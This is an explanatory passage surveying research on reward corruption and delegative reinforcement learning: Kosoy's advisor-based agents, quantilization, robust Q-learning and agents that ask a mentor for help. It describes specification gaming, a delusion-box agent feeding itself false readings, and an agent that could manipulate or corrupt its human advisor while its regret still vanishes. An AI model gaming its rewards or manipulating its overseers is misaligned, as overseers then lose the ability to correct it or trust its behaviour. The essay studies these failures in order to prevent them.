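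*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests the method on harder tasks, with human demonstrations as the set to draw from. The quantilizer ranks the demonstrations by observed reward and imitates only the best. It has a useful guarantee if the true reward can exceed the observed reward by only a limited amount. If the two can differ by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation of all the demonstrations has a guarantee.

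Carey's quantilizers got more true reward than a reward maximizer in all three test environments. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1 percent did substantially better in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. The guarantee applied only in the pinball game. An agent that depends on good demonstrations also still needs human help.

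### Assumptions about the errors themselves

Other researchers leave the agent's evidence as it is and assume more about the corruption. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, let an adversary replace the reward, the observed next state or both, but only at random moments and with a small probability. Their algorithm collects readings in batches, clips the extreme values and updates its estimates once per batch. Its error is no worse than ordinary Q-learning's, apart from a term that depends on the share of corrupted readings. This is the first such guarantee for Q-learning that covers false observations as well as false rewards. But the guarantee requires most readings in every state to be correct, and in the shower all of them are false.

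*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025; first posted in January 2024) allows much more frequent errors. It assumes that the distortion depends only on the true reward, so two states with the same true reward are subject to the same errors. The method divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a classifier to predict how often the reading for a given step falls into each one. It then takes the most frequent interval as the true one.

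They tested the method on four simulated robots, with up to 70 percent of rewards moved to a random other interval. It achieved the best result, or came within 5 percent of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best existing method. Even with six intervals and 70 percent of rewards moved, the true interval is still the most common reading, with 30 percent of the readings against about 14 percent for each of the others. In the shower, however, every reading is 1, so the classifier would confidently learn the wrong value.

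*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) deals with states whose observed reward is wrong on every visit. Mancuso and colleagues assume that the agent knows how far apart any two states are and that the true reward changes only gradually between neighboring states. A corrupt state then stands out as a spike. Their algorithm finds the spikes, after which any common learning method can find the best policy, and it succeeded in two small gridworlds. Whether the assumption about gradual change is reasonable depends on the task. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, a goal tile worth 0.9 among empty tiles worth 0.1 is nearly as sharp a spike as the corrupt tile, so the algorithm could mistake the goal for corruption. It would also miss a wide corrupt region where the false reward rises gently, since no state there would stand out.

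### The cost of visiting every state

Both remedies from Everitt and colleagues begin with the agent visiting every state. This is harmless if the worst that can happen is a false reading, but fatal if one of the states is a trap.

A visit may also be fatal if it changes what the agent observes afterward. The theorems assume that a state is either always corrupt or never corrupt, whatever the agent does, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues list both assumptions as open problems and mention the delusion box as a case where the agent's own actions create the corruption. An agent that has built such a box around itself can no longer compare its readings with those from other states, because every later reading comes from inside the box.

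## An advisor who alone knows the goal

Kosoy's first post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removes the reward readings. The agent doesn't know how its environment works or what the designers want, but the advisor knows both. The agent learns about its goal only from what the advisor does when the agent delegates. It therefore can't be misled by a reward sensor that short-circuits in the shower, though a corrupted advisor can still mislead it.

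The setting is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not know the reward at first. In the kitchen-and-bathroom counterexample, nothing the person did in the kitchen had any effect. Delegation removes this obstacle because the advisor chooses from the agent's own actions. An advisor who would rather be in the bathroom can go there, and the agent sees that choice.

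Kosoy's result applies beyond Markov decision processes. The next observation and the reward may both depend on everything that has happened so far, so each hypothesis must specify how good each possible history is, in addition to describing the environment and the advisor.

### How the advisor chooses

Kosoy does not require a perfect advisor. Let the cost of an action be the long-term value it gives up, on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with the best action available at that moment. The advisor is β-rational if every action satisfies

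probability of the action ≤ e^(−β × cost) × probability of the likeliest action.

The larger β is, the more reliably the advisor avoids actions that lose a lot of value. Suppose the horizon is 100 million rounds, about three years at one decision per second, and β is 1 million. An action that wastes one round loses about one hundred-millionth of the total value. The formula allows the advisor to take it 99 percent as often as the best action, so the advisor may waste almost every second round. A trap that forfeits all future reward loses about all of the total value, so the advisor enters it with a probability of at most e^(−1,000,000), which has more than 430,000 zeros after the decimal point.

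The formula sets only an upper limit, so an advisor who wastes fewer rounds than it allows also qualifies. But the advisor's most likely action must always be optimal, because if it were even slightly suboptimal, the formula would require its probability to be smaller than itself. A chess player who most often plays a slightly inferior opening is therefore not β-rational for any β, however small the disadvantage.

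Real people are almost the opposite of the minimal advisor. Most do far better than a coin flip at everyday choices, but everyone's probability of making an accidental mistake is higher than e^(−1,000,000).

### When the agent acts alone

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, all equally probable, and updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation, including each action it sees the advisor take. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls to t^(−1/3) or below, which is about 0.2 percent in the example. For each action, it then averages the cost over the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If the lowest average is less than

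t^(−1/3) / β,

the agent takes that action itself. Otherwise it delegates.

In the example, the threshold is about 2 × 10^(−9), or roughly a fifth of one round's reward. This agent asks when a mistake could lose too much reward, whereas Clouse's agent asked when its value estimates were close together. It has no reason to ask when choosing between two actions that are equally good under every hypothesis.

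The proof depends on each delegation being informative. Suppose that every action's loss, averaged over the agent's hypotheses, is above the threshold. Under any single hypothesis, the action the advisor takes most often has zero loss. That action therefore can't be the same under every hypothesis, so seeing what the advisor chooses shifts the agent's beliefs.

It may not shift them much. Distinguishing two coins whose chances of heads differ by a small amount d takes on the order of 1/d² tosses. Similarly, Kosoy proves that each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by at least a constant times (β × threshold)² on average. The uncertainty starts at ln N and cannot fall below 0, which limits the number of delegations.

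### Why β must outgrow t^(2/3)

A commenter on the post explains where the exponent comes from by writing the threshold as t^(−1/x)/β for some number x. With a lower threshold, the agent loses less when it acts alone but delegates more often to an advisor who makes mistakes.

The agent acts alone in at most about t rounds that matter and loses less than the threshold in each, so it loses at most about t^(1−1/x)/β in total when acting alone. Since β × threshold is t^(−1/x), the number of delegations is at most on the order of t^(2/x). Each delegation loses at most about 1/β, because the advisor rarely takes actions with large losses, and a loss c multiplied by the factor e^(−βc) never exceeds 1/(eβ). The total loss from delegation is therefore at most about t^(2/x)/β.

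| x | Loss from acting alone | Delegations | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | t^(1/2)/β | t | t/β |
| 3 | t^(2/3)/β | t^(2/3) | t^(2/3)/β |
| 4 | t^(3/4)/β | t^(1/2) | t^(1/2)/β |

The larger of the two losses determines the order of the combined loss, and it is smallest when they are equal. That happens when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, so x = 3. The combined loss is then of order t^(2/3)/β, which goes to 0 only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

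The threshold gives another way to see this. One round's reward is worth about 1/t on the 0-to-1 scale. If β were exactly t^(2/3), the threshold would also be 1/t, and the agent could waste every round without ever having a reason to ask for help. If β grows faster than that, the threshold falls below the value of a single round.

The agent can also lose reward by dropping the true hypothesis, which happens with a probability of at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3). This probability also goes to 0 as the horizon grows, whatever β is. Therefore, if β grows faster than t^(2/3) and one of the hypotheses is true, the agent's regret goes to 0. This theorem extends to infinite lists of hypotheses that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because the agent can consider more of them as its horizon lengthens.

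An advisor can meet the condition while often choosing the worse action. One example is an advisor who takes an action worth 1 about 2.7 times as often as an action worth 0, regardless of the horizon, in an environment where each reward depends only on the latest action and observation. The loss from the worse action is 1/t, so this advisor's β is t, which is more than the theorem requires. For advisors of this quality, total unscaled regret grows no faster than t^(2/3), the rate Kosoy gives in the October post.

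The agent doesn't need this particular rule. If any policy achieves vanishing regret on a list of hypotheses, then the policy with the highest expected value under a prior that gives each hypothesis nonzero probability does too, for the same reason as with the true-reward agent with cross-checking. But the smaller a hypothesis's prior probability, the longer the horizon may have to be before the agent does well if that hypothesis is true. Kosoy leaves open how much harm an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

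### Three actions and six hypotheses

Kosoy works through a small environment in the comments. Action 0 leads to a trap with a reward of 0 forever. Action 1 earns 0 for the round, action 2 earns 1, and neither has a lasting effect. The agent knows that one action is fatal, one useless and one good, but not which is which, so it has six hypotheses. It delegates for at most t^(2/3) rounds, up to a constant factor, then repeats the advisor's most frequent action forever.

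Suppose that the horizon is again 100 million rounds, β is again 1 million, and the advisor is only as good as the formula requires. The advisor then takes the good action 50.25 percent of the time and the useless one 49.75 percent. After three delegations on average, the agent has seen both actions and can rule out that either is the trap, which leaves two hypotheses.

Deciding between the two takes far longer. Each time the advisor takes one of the actions, the odds that this action is the good one rise by 1 percent, and they fall by about as much each time the advisor takes the other. The agent delegates as long as its chance of picking the useless action is above about 22 percent, because the expected loss exceeds the threshold only above that level. The chance falls below it once one action leads the other by 130 choices, which takes about 15,000 delegations on average. The agent then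 takes the leading action for the rest of the three years. It never finds out whether it chose correctly, because it sees no rewards.

A 22 percent chance of earning nothing is a poor result for an agent with 100 million rounds. It could have kept asking until it was 99 percent sure, which would have taken about 90,000 delegations, less than 0.1 percent of the horizon. Kosoy chose the threshold so that the proof would work for every possible list of hypotheses, and it is much too lax in this case. An agent that maximized its expected value would ask for longer. The general bounds are looser still. They allow about 70 million delegations here, and the regret bound is about 77 on a scale that ends at 1. The theorem guarantees what happens in the limit, but it gives no useful bound for this agent at this horizon.

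The condition on β is also stricter than the example requires. A patient agent needs on the order of (t/β)² delegations to find the good action. This number goes to zero as a share of the horizon whenever β grows faster than the square root of t.

The agent learned about the trap almost immediately and used nearly all of its delegations to learn the goal. If it could observe its rewards, it could learn the goal in two rounds by trying the two safe actions itself. The October post gives the agent a reward signal, so the advisor only has to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take a good one.

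All the delegations happen at the beginning because the environment has only one state outside the trap. In a larger environment, an agent might act alone for a long time and then reach a situation where its hypotheses disagree again.

### An advisor who might fall into the trap

Everitt, who was first author on the 2017 impossibility paper, objected in the comments that an advisor who merely prefers better actions still takes every action with some probability, including the fatal one. An agent that relies on this advisor therefore has a positive probability of falling into a trap and losing reward in every later round. Its total regret then grows in proportion to time, which a learning agent is supposed to avoid.

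The argument is correct for a fixed agent and a fixed advisor. If they fall into the trap with probability p, their expected loss over t rounds is about p × t. Kosoy replies that both policies in the theorem depend on the horizon. As t grows, β grows and the probability of falling into the trap shrinks toward 0, so the expected loss, p(t) × t, grows more slowly than t.

Everitt also asked why the agent would ever stop delegating, if there is always some chance that an action is catastrophic. A trap can reduce the agent's total discounted reward by at most 1, because each reward is bounded and later rewards are discounted, so a sufficiently small chance of a trap is an acceptable risk. But an agent that always delegates to the minimal advisor in the three-action example gets only about half of the available reward. The theorem still holds if designers add a penalty for each delegation.

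Kosoy's reply settles the mathematical question, but it makes the odd demand that the human advisor become more careful as the agent plans further ahead. People do take more care when more is at stake, but they cannot reduce accidental slips without limit. Suppose an advisor takes the fatal action by accident once in a million choices. With 15,000 delegations, the agent has a 1.5 percent chance of entering the trap, which many designers might accept. If the horizon is 10^12 rounds and β grows to 10^9 for all other choices, the agent delegates about 3.5 million times, and the chance of a fatal slip is about 97 percent. An advisor with a constant error rate thus becomes more dangerous as the horizon lengthens, while the theorem's guarantee becomes strong only for long horizons.

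### Corruption as an event to avoid

So far we have assumed that the advisor remains trustworthy. Kosoy accounts for sabotage, manipulation and replacement of the advisor by treating corruption as an irreversible event that may occur at some point in the history. The theorem assumes nothing about the advisor's behavior after this event.

The event must be avoidable, meaning that some policy gets nearly all of the achievable value while keeping the probability of corruption close to 0 for much longer than the horizon. After ten horizons, for example, the remaining rewards carry less than 0.005 percent of the total weight, so corruption then would hardly matter. The definition excludes tasks in which the agent cannot succeed without corrupting its advisor.

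Before the event, the advisor must be β-rational in a deliberately pessimistic version of the environment, where the agent starts to minimize the designers' utility as soon as corruption occurs. If the household robot can earn 0.8 per round by baking cakes and 0 at worst, an action that immediately corrupts the advisor loses about 0.8, so the advisor avoids it almost as strictly as it would avoid a trap.

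The proof is short because the pessimistic version fixes the value after corruption at the worst achievable level. The corrupted advisor cannot affect that value, so the earlier argument applies unchanged and yields an agent that is nearly optimal in the pessimistic version. Any policy does at least as well in the real environment as in the pessimistic one, and the best achievable value is almost the same in both because corruption is avoidable. The agent is therefore nearly optimal in the real environment too.

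Kosoy concedes that this much aversion to corruption "seems much too strong". Suppose the advisor can download a recipe collection that would raise the robot's reward from 0.80 to 0.82 per round, but there is a 5 percent chance that the file lets an intruder take over the advice channel. If the robot earned 0, the worst possible reward, in every round after a takeover, the download would reduce the expected reward to 0.95 × 0.82, or about 0.78. But a robot that already knows how to bake could ignore the intruder and go on earning 0.80. The expected reward would then be about 0.82, so a sensible advisor would download the file, whereas Kosoy's definition requires the advisor to refuse with near certainty.

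Kosoy points out that by the time corruption occurs, the agent may have learned enough to detect it and continue without the advisor. Even an agent that has learned nothing can usually do better than the worst possible policy. Kosoy's follow-up, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017), replaces the definition with one that also allows partial corruption.

### The brick

A commenter, possibly the same one who derived the exponent from the two losses, objected that the definition of "avoidable" is nearly empty. In the commenter's example, somebody throws a brick at the agent in the second round. The agent can dodge it, and being hit hurts only briefly. The commenter argued that the hit counts as avoidable even for a series of policies that always stand still and get hit, because they lose almost no long-term value and avoid the brick during the first round.

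This assumes the definition requires the agent to avoid the event only for a period that may be as short as one round. But the post says the period must grow faster than the horizon, so it soon includes the second round, and a policy that stands still no longer meets the condition. The hit still counts as avoidable, but only because another policy dodges the brick, which is what "avoidable" ordinarily means.

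The objector's broader conclusion, that the formalism only accounts for lasting losses, is more accurate. The theorem guarantees that the agent gets nearly all of the achievable value, but not that the advisor remains uncorrupted. An agent that has already learned its goal might manipulate the advisor without reducing its own later rewards, and its regret would still go to 0. Designers who consider manipulation wrong in itself would have to penalize it in the reward function, so that the advisor's behavior reflects the penalty.

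### An advisor with beliefs instead of knowledge

Human advisors rarely know the true environment. Kosoy calls the assumption that they do unrealistic but argues that nothing can fully replace it, because of cases like the two-environment example. A designer can reasonably ask that the agent do as well as possible given what people know.

A corollary to the theorem covers an advisor who has probabilities for the possible environments and is β-rational according to them. The agent starts out uncertain about the environment and about the advisor's beliefs and goals, but it assumes that the advisor's beliefs are calibrated. If the advisor considers an environment 90 percent likely, the agent would too once it knew the advisor's beliefs. The corollary shows that as the horizon grows, the agent's expected value under the advisor's probabilities approaches the highest that any policy could achieve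 under them.

Suppose a control panel has a red lever and a blue one. One starts a machine that yields a reward of 1 forever, and the other destroys the machine. The advisor is 90 percent sure that red is the right lever, so the agent learns to pull red. Under the advisor's beliefs, pulling red has an expected value of 0.9, and no policy can do better. If blue was the right lever, the agent destroys the machine and the corollary still holds. An overconfident advisor makes the agent overconfident too, because the agent has no independent reason to doubt the advisor's beliefs.

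Errors about things the agent can safely check are less serious. A second corollary covers advisors who consider only environments that an agent could learn by itself once it knew the goal. Suppose an advisor wants coffee and wrongly thinks the machine is probably on the second floor. The agent can infer from the advisor's behavior that the goal is coffee, look on the second floor, and then try the other floors. Under this corollary, the agent's regret goes to 0 in every environment the advisor considers possible, even those the advisor thinks unlikely. If the advisor has ruled out the true environment completely, neither corollary applies.

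## How the agent decides when to delegate

A β-rational advisor has to avoid traps and also reveal the goal. In the 2019 workshop paper, Kosoy assumes the agent knows what each state is worth, so the advisor still has to avoid traps but can be much worse at everything else. The rewards in this paper are never corrupted.

Kosoy usually relaxes one demand at a time. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes starting with as many simplifying assumptions as the core of the problem allows, then removing them after finding a solution.

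### The sane advisor

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in. The long-run value of an action is the highest total, on the 0-to-1 scale, that the agent can still reach after taking it, in the limit of an infinitely long horizon. Temporary losses vanish in this limit, so an action that only wastes 1,000 rounds has the same long-run value as the best action. An action that leads into a trap has a lower one.

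An advisor is ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action whose long-run value is below the best available, and it takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε. An optimal action here is one that is best for every sufficiently long horizon. The number ε can be small, but it must be positive because Kosoy's agent only takes actions that the advisor might also take.

The definition of a sane advisor allows very poor ones. Suppose there are ten safe actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 per round while the others give 0. An advisor who picks at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would average 0.1 per round at any horizon, so it has to learn when to stop delegating.

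However, the definition of a sane advisor is stricter about traps than β-rationality, which allows a tiny probability of entering one. A sane advisor's probability of entering a trap must be exactly 0, and the algorithm depends on this.

### The algorithm

Each of the agent's N hypotheses specifies where every action leads and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. All hypotheses share the same reward function. (If the designers don't know what a state is worth, they can make the reward reading part of the state. The hypotheses can then differ in which reading follows an action.) The agent starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/N and divides time into intervals of T rounds.

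1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. In each round, it looks up the best action under that hypothesis.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis still on its list. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
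5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The agent may discard its current hypothesis partway through an interval. For the rest of that interval, it takes any action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates if no such action exists.

Kosoy takes the method of drawing a hypothesis and following it for a while, called posterior sampling, from a 2013 paper by Osband, Russo and Van Roy. It makes the agent sometimes try less likely hypotheses instead of always following the most likely one. Kosoy adds the check in step 3, which keeps the agent out of traps. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, every action the agent takes by itself is one the real advisor might take in the same state, and a sane advisor never takes a fatal one. The agent can therefore enter a trap only after it has discarded the true hypothesis.

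### A boiler with two settings

Suppose the household robot also looks after a boiler that it can set to normal or boost. Each round, the boiler is worth 0.5 on normal, 1 on boost and 0 if it is cracked. The robot has two hypotheses. Under the first, boost works, and the advisor chooses it one time in eight and normal otherwise. Under the second, boost cracks the boiler permanently, and the advisor always chooses normal. The advisor is sane under both for ε = 0.1. Let η be 0.01 and T be 75.

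If the robot draws the hypothesis that boost is fatal, it leaves the boiler on normal for 75 rounds. The advisor might choose normal under both hypotheses, so the robot does not delegate and learns nothing. On average, one such interval passes before the robot draws the hypothesis that boost works. Boost is then its best action, but the advisor would never choose boost if it were fatal, so the robot delegates.

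If boost does work, the advisor chooses it after about eight delegations on average. That choice rules out the fatal hypothesis, so the robot uses boost from then on. The robot then earns 1 per round, whereas the advisor's own choices would earn about 0.56.

If boost is fatal, the advisor chooses normal every time, and each choice multiplies the odds that boost works by 7/8. After 35 delegations, the probability that boost works is below 1 percent. The robot discards that hypothesis, leaves the boiler on normal and never delegates again.

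The robot can also discard the true hypothesis by chance. If boost works, there is a 0.9 percent chance that the advisor still chooses normal 35 times in a row, and the robot then gives up half of the available reward forever.

Kosoy accepts this risk so that the agent can act when it is nearly certain that an action is safe. Without step 5, even a one-in-a-billion hypothesis under which the advisor never uses boost would make the robot delegate instead of using boost, until the advisor happened to choose it.

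The example also shows why the advisor's probability of a fatal action has to be exactly 0. Suppose the designers allow for slips by assuming that the advisor chooses boost once in a billion times even if it is fatal. The advisor might now choose boost under both hypotheses, so the robot no longer has a reason to delegate at step 3, and in half of all runs its first action is to set the boiler to boost. A check that ignored very small probabilities would avoid this, but Kosoy's theorem does not cover advisors who slip. MIRI mentions separate results by Kosoy, on mitigating catastrophes, that make less strict assumptions about the advisor.

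### States that nobody has visited

Step 3 allows the agent to do things it has not seen the advisor do, because the agent consults its hypotheses about the advisor, and these cover every state, including those that neither the agent nor the advisor has ever visited. If the house has 1,000 boilers of the same make and both hypotheses apply to all of them, the robot can watch the advisor boost one boiler and then boost the other 999 without asking.

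How far the agent generalizes depends on its list of hypotheses. The designers might include a hypothesis under which boost works upstairs but cracks the boilers in the basement. Results upstairs are no evidence against this hypothesis, so the robot delegates again when it first wants to boost a basement boiler. If the basement boilers are different and the designers didn't think to include this hypothesis, the robot boosts them without delegating and cracks them all.

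### Why delegations are few

As in Kosoy's first post, each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least a minimum amount on average, and the uncertainty starts at only ln N nats. With two equally likely hypotheses, the uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

When the agent delegates in step 3, at least two of its hypotheses disagree about how often the advisor takes the intended action. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 again, the rate is more than 10 percent under the hypothesis the agent is following and zero under another. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least 1 percent, because the agent discards any that fall below that.

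Averaging the agent's predictions over all its hypotheses gives a probability p that the advisor takes the intended action. One of the two hypotheses must differ from this average by at least 0.038 nats, according to the standard measure of the distance between two predictions. If p is above about 3.7 percent, it is the hypothesis that predicts 0, and if p is lower, it is the one that predicts more than 10 percent. That hypothesis is true with a probability of at least 0.01, so the expected gain from the delegation is at least 0.00038 nats.

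In general, the minimum is

η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)),

which for small ε is roughly 0.37 × η × ε. The same minimum applies when the agent delegates because no action is possible for the advisor under all the remaining hypotheses. Whatever the advisor does then rules out at least one of them.

The expected number of delegations is at most ln N divided by this minimum. For two hypotheses, that is 0.693 / 0.00038, or about 1,820. The robot with the boiler needs at most 35 delegations. Its two hypotheses start out equally likely, and its first delegation yields about 0.045 nats, about 120 times the minimum. The bound is much higher because it also covers agents that learn only the minimum from each delegation.

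The minimum gain is proportional to ε, whereas in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* it was proportional to the square of a small number. The agent now has to distinguish an advisor who sometimes does something from one who never does, which can take just one observation. In the earlier paper, it had to compare slightly different frequencies.

The bound grows faster than ln N as hypotheses are added, because the threshold η has to be below 1/N. Otherwise, the agent would discard every hypothesis at the start. With 1,000 hypotheses, η = 0.0005 and the same ε, the bound is about 360,000 delegations.

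### Discarding the true hypothesis

The calculation assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct given everything it has seen. But an agent that sets a probability of 0.9 percent to 0 no longer follows Bayes' rule, so the information argument doesn't strictly apply to it.

Kosoy avoids this problem with an imaginary environment that sends the agent an additional signal. The signal identifies the true hypothesis if that hypothesis's probability has fallen below η, and is blank otherwise. Discarding the hypotheses below η is correct reasoning when the signal is blank, because none of them can be the true one. The agent therefore never discards the true hypothesis, so it never enters a trap, and the bound on delegations holds exactly.

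The real agent behaves the same way unless it discards the true hypothesis. At each discard, the chance that the true hypothesis is among those below η is at most η, and there can be at most N − 1 discards before the list is empty. The probability that the real and imaginary environments differ is therefore at most about ηN, averaged over which hypothesis is true. For the boiler, this bound is 2 percent. The actual average is about 0.5 percent, because the robot can discard the true hypothesis only if boost works.

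### The regret bound

Kosoy's theorem shows that the agent's regret, averaged over the hypotheses and on the 0-to-1 scale, is at most a constant times the sum of the four kinds of loss in this table. |A| is the number of actions, and τ is roughly how many rounds' worth of reward the agent can lose from an ordinary, recoverable mistake.

| Source of the loss | Term | With a larger η | With a longer T |
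|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN | grows | no change |
| Changing plans between intervals | τ/T | no change | shrinks |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | √((1−γ) T ln N / η) | shrinks | grows |
| Delegating | (1−γ) T ln N (1/ε + \|A\|) / η² | shrinks | grows |

The second term arises because the agent may have to undo the effects of its old plan whenever it draws a new hypothesis. If the robot has carried its tools to the wrong end of the house, it has to carry them back. The third term stays small because following a wrong hypothesis loses reward only if the rewards depend on which hypothesis is true, and in that case the agent learns which one is true by trying them out.

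Kosoy balances the terms by making η proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T proportional to (1−γ)^(−1/4). All four terms, and therefore the regret, are then of order (1−γ)^(1/4). Since 1−γ is about 1/t for a horizon t, a horizon 10,000 times as long reduces the bound by a factor of 10. In unscaled rewards, total regret grows no faster than t^(3/4). The number of delegations grows as t^(1/4), so the share of rounds in which the agent delegates quickly goes to 0.

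For the boiler, Kosoy's formulas give η = 0.01 and T = 75 at a horizon of about 310 million rounds. If boost works, the robot's regret is about 0.005, nearly all from the 0.9 percent chance that it discards the true hypothesis. The robot loses about 40 rounds of reward out of 310 million to the eight delegations and the interval it spends on normal, so a much smaller η would be better here. With η = 0.0001, the robot asks up to 69 times instead of 35, and the risk of discarding the true hypothesis falls to 0.01 percent.

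The designers have to choose η and T in advance for a particular horizon. A robot with η = 0.01 that runs for much longer than planned doesn't improve further, because its 0.9 percent chance of having given up on boost stays the same. For a horizon 16 times as long, the designers would have to halve η and double T.

The number of hypotheses, N, is a more serious limit. The bound for any single hypothesis is proportional to N^(3/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten times as many hypotheses, the horizon has to be more than a million times as long to keep the bound the same. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions. The assumption of a finite set of fully visible states also excludes agents like the one with the bucket over its head.

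### Whether the list contains the truth

Rohin Shah summarized the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* (2019). He doubted that a fatal accident is the main danger and worried more about a capable system taking an irreversible action on purpose. Kosoy replied that most such cases also come down to ignorance, and gave the example of a hypothesis that predicts everything correctly for a long time, then makes one false prediction that would lead the agent to do something fatal. Until then, the evidence fits both this hypothesis and the true one, so the agent still considers both. When the false prediction makes the fatal action look best, the advisor would never take that action under the true hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice then counts against the false hypothesis.

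This works only if the true hypothesis is on the list and has enough probability. Shah thought the main difficulty was finding the right hypotheses. Kosoy answered that any system capable enough to cause or prevent a catastrophe needs sophisticated models of the world anyway, including models of people, so modeling the advisor too would not be much harder. Shah was not convinced and expected far more hypotheses to support capable behavior than behavior that is both capable and safe. Shah also doubted that real systems would have an explicit list at all.

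Shah then asked whether delegation makes the agent any safer than having a human review every action would. Kosoy said that the current version is more or less a form of such a review that takes less human work. For the boiler, the advisor makes at most 35 decisions instead of 310 million. But an agent whose safety amounts to a review can't be safer than the reviewer's judgment allows.

### Similar states instead of hypotheses

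Plaut and colleagues object to the list for a practical reason. Updating the probabilities of all hypotheses is feasible for a short list but intractable in complex environments. They also allow infinitely many states, since a real agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. (They write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states. That number does not appear in the bound, though a larger environment may well require more hypotheses and make mistakes more costly.)

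They replace the hypotheses about the environment with an assumption about similarity. If the advisor, whom they call the mentor, took an action in one state, the agent can take the same action in another state and do only slightly worse than the mentor would there. The loss is at most a constant times the distance between the two states. For instance, a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as one of 3.1 millimeters. The agent also knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must not be too complex. It predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the nearest state in which it has seen the mentor do that. If this state is close enough, the agent acts on its prediction, and otherwise it asks. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it needs to have seen a similar state before it acts on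 its own.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024, final version 2025) that without the limit on complexity, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in each is independent of the others. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 100 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 99 percent of the sections. If a wrong guess has an average probability of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds without one is about 4 in a million. In Kosoy's framework, the same problem would require a list of 2^10,000 hypotheses.

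With the limit in place, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time, but only slightly more slowly if a state has many features. For a state described by n numbers, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives a rate of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is now the total number of rounds. With n = 1 this is T^(3/4), the same exponent as Kosoy's. With n = 10, halving the average regret takes about 4 million times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of the distance between states.

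Neither agent ever observes its payoffs. In the 2024 paper, a payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, which nobody could observe in reality. In the later paper, payoffs are ordinary rewards, but the algorithm ignores them and learns only from the mentor's actions. A faulty sensor in the shower therefore cannot mislead it, but a manipulated mentor could, because both papers assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy and reports it correctly. False observations could also make a strange state look familiar. Ignoring rewards has a drawback too, since Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor rather than the best policy. If the mentor always leaves the boiler on normal, an agent that does the same has no regret.

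Kosoy's 2019 agent plans with rewards, which lets it do better than its advisor but also exposes it to false rewards. If the reward for standing in the shower is wrongly 1, the best policy under every hypothesis leads there. The robot would delegate at the bathroom door only if, under one of its hypotheses, the advisor would never enter. If the advisor sometimes goes in to clean, the robot has no reason to delegate there, so it enters and stays in the shower. Shah raised this problem in the comments on the Alignment Newsletter, pointing out that the agent maximizes a fixed reward function and cannot learn a new one. Kosoy replied that corrupt states require a small change to the hypotheses.

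## The guarantee for corrupted states

Before the agent starts, the designers rewrite each hypothesis by replacing all corrupt states with a single state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is 0. The agent then runs the same algorithm as before. Under the hypothesis that the shower is corrupt, the robot now expects a reward of 0 forever once it steps in, so it treats the shower like a cracked boiler.

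This hypothesis is deliberately wrong. The real robot could walk out of the shower again, and its sensor would read 1 there. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* proves that an agent with such hypotheses still gets nearly all the true reward available in the real house, provided its advisor is what Kosoy calls locally sane.

### The locally sane advisor

A history h is the record of all actions and observations so far. Each hypothesis has a function S that assigns a state S(h) to every history, and a set U of uncorrupt states. The advisor takes action a after history h with probability σ(a | h).

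The definition also needs a finer measure of what an action costs. For long horizons, the value of an action is a series in 1 − γ:

V⁰ + V¹ × (1 − γ) + ½V² × (1 − γ)² + …

With a horizon of 1,000 rounds, 1 − γ is about 0.001. Cracking the boiler lowers V⁰, the long-run value, and loses a fixed share of all future reward. Wasting one round lowers only V¹, a loss of about 0.001. Receiving a single reward one round late lowers only V², a loss of about 0.000001.

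A⁰(s) is the set of actions in state s with the highest V⁰. A¹(s) contains the actions in A⁰(s) with the highest V¹, and A²(s) contains the actions in A¹(s) with the highest V². An action in A¹(s) wastes no rounds but may delay a reward, while an action in A²(s) also avoids the delay.

An advisor is locally ε-sane if the starting state is in U and the following conditions hold after every history h that ends in an uncorrupt state:

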